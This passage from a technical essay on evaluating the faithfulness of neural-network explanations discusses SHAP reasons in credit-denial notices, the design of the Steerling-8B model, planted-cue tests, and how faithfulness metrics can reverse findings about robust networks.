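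On this view, a better measure of faithfulness wouldn't end the disagreement, because someone has to say what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues accept three kinds of reason for a choice: the form of the explanation and the question it answers, the rules that govern it, and the purpose it serves.

Their test case is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a form of SHAP. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in their scores among groups of features, and selects the groups with the largest shares as the reasons.

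A reference near the passing score is fairly easy to justify. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, an example in the official guidance compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

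Interactions are harder to treat. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had the credit use wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

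Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to have any effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Their approach can rule out some criteria for a given use, but it doesn't guarantee that one will remain. It also gives researchers some room to pick a use that suits their results, unless they commit to one before running the test.

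### Training the network for the test

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* changes the network to make the test fair. For an explanation to be faithful, its scores must predict how interventions change a logit (agreement), and training must have prepared the network for those interventions (validity). The altered bank classifier fails validity because its training data included no applicants with income but no taxes.

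Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, was built to meet these conditions. In training, a mask symbol replaces a varying share of the words, and the model learns to fill them in. The symbol therefore comes to mean "no information here", and inputs with masked words resemble the model's training data. The model also routes its output through a layer of concepts, some named, such as a topic or a tone, and others unnamed. Each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder.

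For changes made in that final layer, the concept scores match the measured effects exactly, by construction. The scores for input words are less reliable. They come from Integrated Gradients with the mask symbol as the baseline, and the method's completeness property fixes only their sum. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, each feature scores ½, but removing either one lowers the output by 1. The method also evaluates gradients at blends of a word and the mask symbol, although the model is trained only on unblended words and mask symbols. Because the scores are computed for a single logit, a concept that raised every word's logit equally would score highly without changing any probability.

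The best evidence for the validity condition is a failed attempt to steer a late version of the model towards chosen concepts by adding their directions to its internal activity. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team pushed, and the text got worse. The team concluded that the model's training had never included such changes. They later compared two training runs that differed only in whether they included these changes, and a language model scored the results on scales from 0 to 2. Including the changes raised text quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but barely raised the presence of the chosen concept, from 1.21 to 1.24.

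Concepts account for about 88 percent of the size of the final model's logits, but that figure includes unnamed concepts, which no one has described. The model averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 percent for six open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The extra layer accounts for about 4 percent of the parameters. In smaller models, the layer's effect on how performance improved with computation did not grow with scale.

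At first, training on missing words also hurt the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The score fell by about a quarter from its peak under the original schedule, which raised the typical share of masked words from 20 to 80 percent. A more even mix of masking levels fixed this. A valid deletion test is therefore possible with moderate trade-offs, but only for networks trained with the test in mind.

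### Planting the evidence

Researchers can avoid relying on deletion scores by building data in which they know what a correct map should mark. They plant a cue, confirm from the network's behaviour that it relies on the cue, and check whether the map marks it. This tests more than randomizing the network's weights, which shows only whether the map depends on the network at all.

The results so far are mixed. Maps reliably revealed the coloured square that Bang and colleagues planted, but in the study by Yeh and colleagues, people could not tell from the usual gradient-based maps whether a classifier relied on the photograph or the caption.

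Researchers can also use planted evidence to test faithfulness metrics. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) examined language models that answer questions from supplied documents, using artificial settings designed to check whether highlighted words indicate which context the model used. Highlights that scored well on faithfulness did not necessarily indicate this reliably. Sun suggests treating comprehensiveness and sufficiency as narrow diagnostic tests, because deleting text can remove useful context as well as evidence, and each score checks only one kind of dependence.

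It is uncertain how far such findings carry over to ordinary networks. A planted cue is usually bold and easy to separate from everything else, whereas an ordinary network may combine thousands of weak, overlapping cues. A method that finds a coloured square may still miss a faint texture spread across a lung. But if a method misses a bold cue that the network demonstrably uses, there is little reason to trust it with fainter ones.

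A network may also use more than the planted cue. In the clothing study, guided networks seemed to rely on both the garment and the shortcut, so no single ranking was clearly correct. Moayeri and colleagues showed that adversarial training can change how much a network relies on a misleading cue, so researchers comparing robust and ordinary networks would have to measure each network's reliance on the cue before judging its maps.

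### How the choice of test can reverse a finding

In the earlier data, where feature $b$ is always half of feature $a$, an ordinary network might compute $0.9a + 0.2b$. Training against attacks with a per-feature limit favours $a$ alone, while training against attacks with a Euclidean limit favours $0.8a + 0.4b$. At $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, all three networks output 1, and gradient times input gives each feature's exact contribution in all three.

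| Network | Contributions of $a$ and $b$ | Comprehensiveness | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Robust, per-feature limit | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Robust, Euclidean limit | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.90 | 1 |

All three maps are perfectly faithful, and their scores differ only because the networks rely on $a$ and $b$ in different proportions. Yet one study would report that robustness improves faithfulness, and another that robustness reduces it.

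Two faithfulness measures can rank a pair of networks in opposite orders, even with exactly the same deletions, if one network is more confident than the other. The ordinary ResNet-50 tested by Nourelahi and colleagues gave its predicted class an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one gave 0.56. Suppose deletion halves both averages, to 0.445 and 0.28. The researchers' Deletion test measures the probability that remains, where lower is better, so the robust network scores better. Comprehensiveness measures the probability lost, where higher is better, so the ordinary network scores better.

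A faithfulness test's validity also depends on how the test changes the input. Adversarial training prepares a network for tiny changes, so a test based on tiny changes is more valid for that network than for an ordinary one. Neither network has necessarily trained on large deletions. Infidelity under slight noise and a deletion test could therefore favour different networks, even if both were calculated correctly.

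Comparing each map with a random map for the same network removes part of the problem. This comparison showed how much of REGEX's gain on Amazon reviews was unrelated to the explanations. Srinivas and Fleuret had the same problem when they compared maps from differently trained networks, because a network that tolerates missing pixels scores well with almost any map. Their second test held tolerance fixed by applying all the maps to one ordinary network. But it measured how well a robust network's map describes that ordinary network, rather than the robust network it came from.
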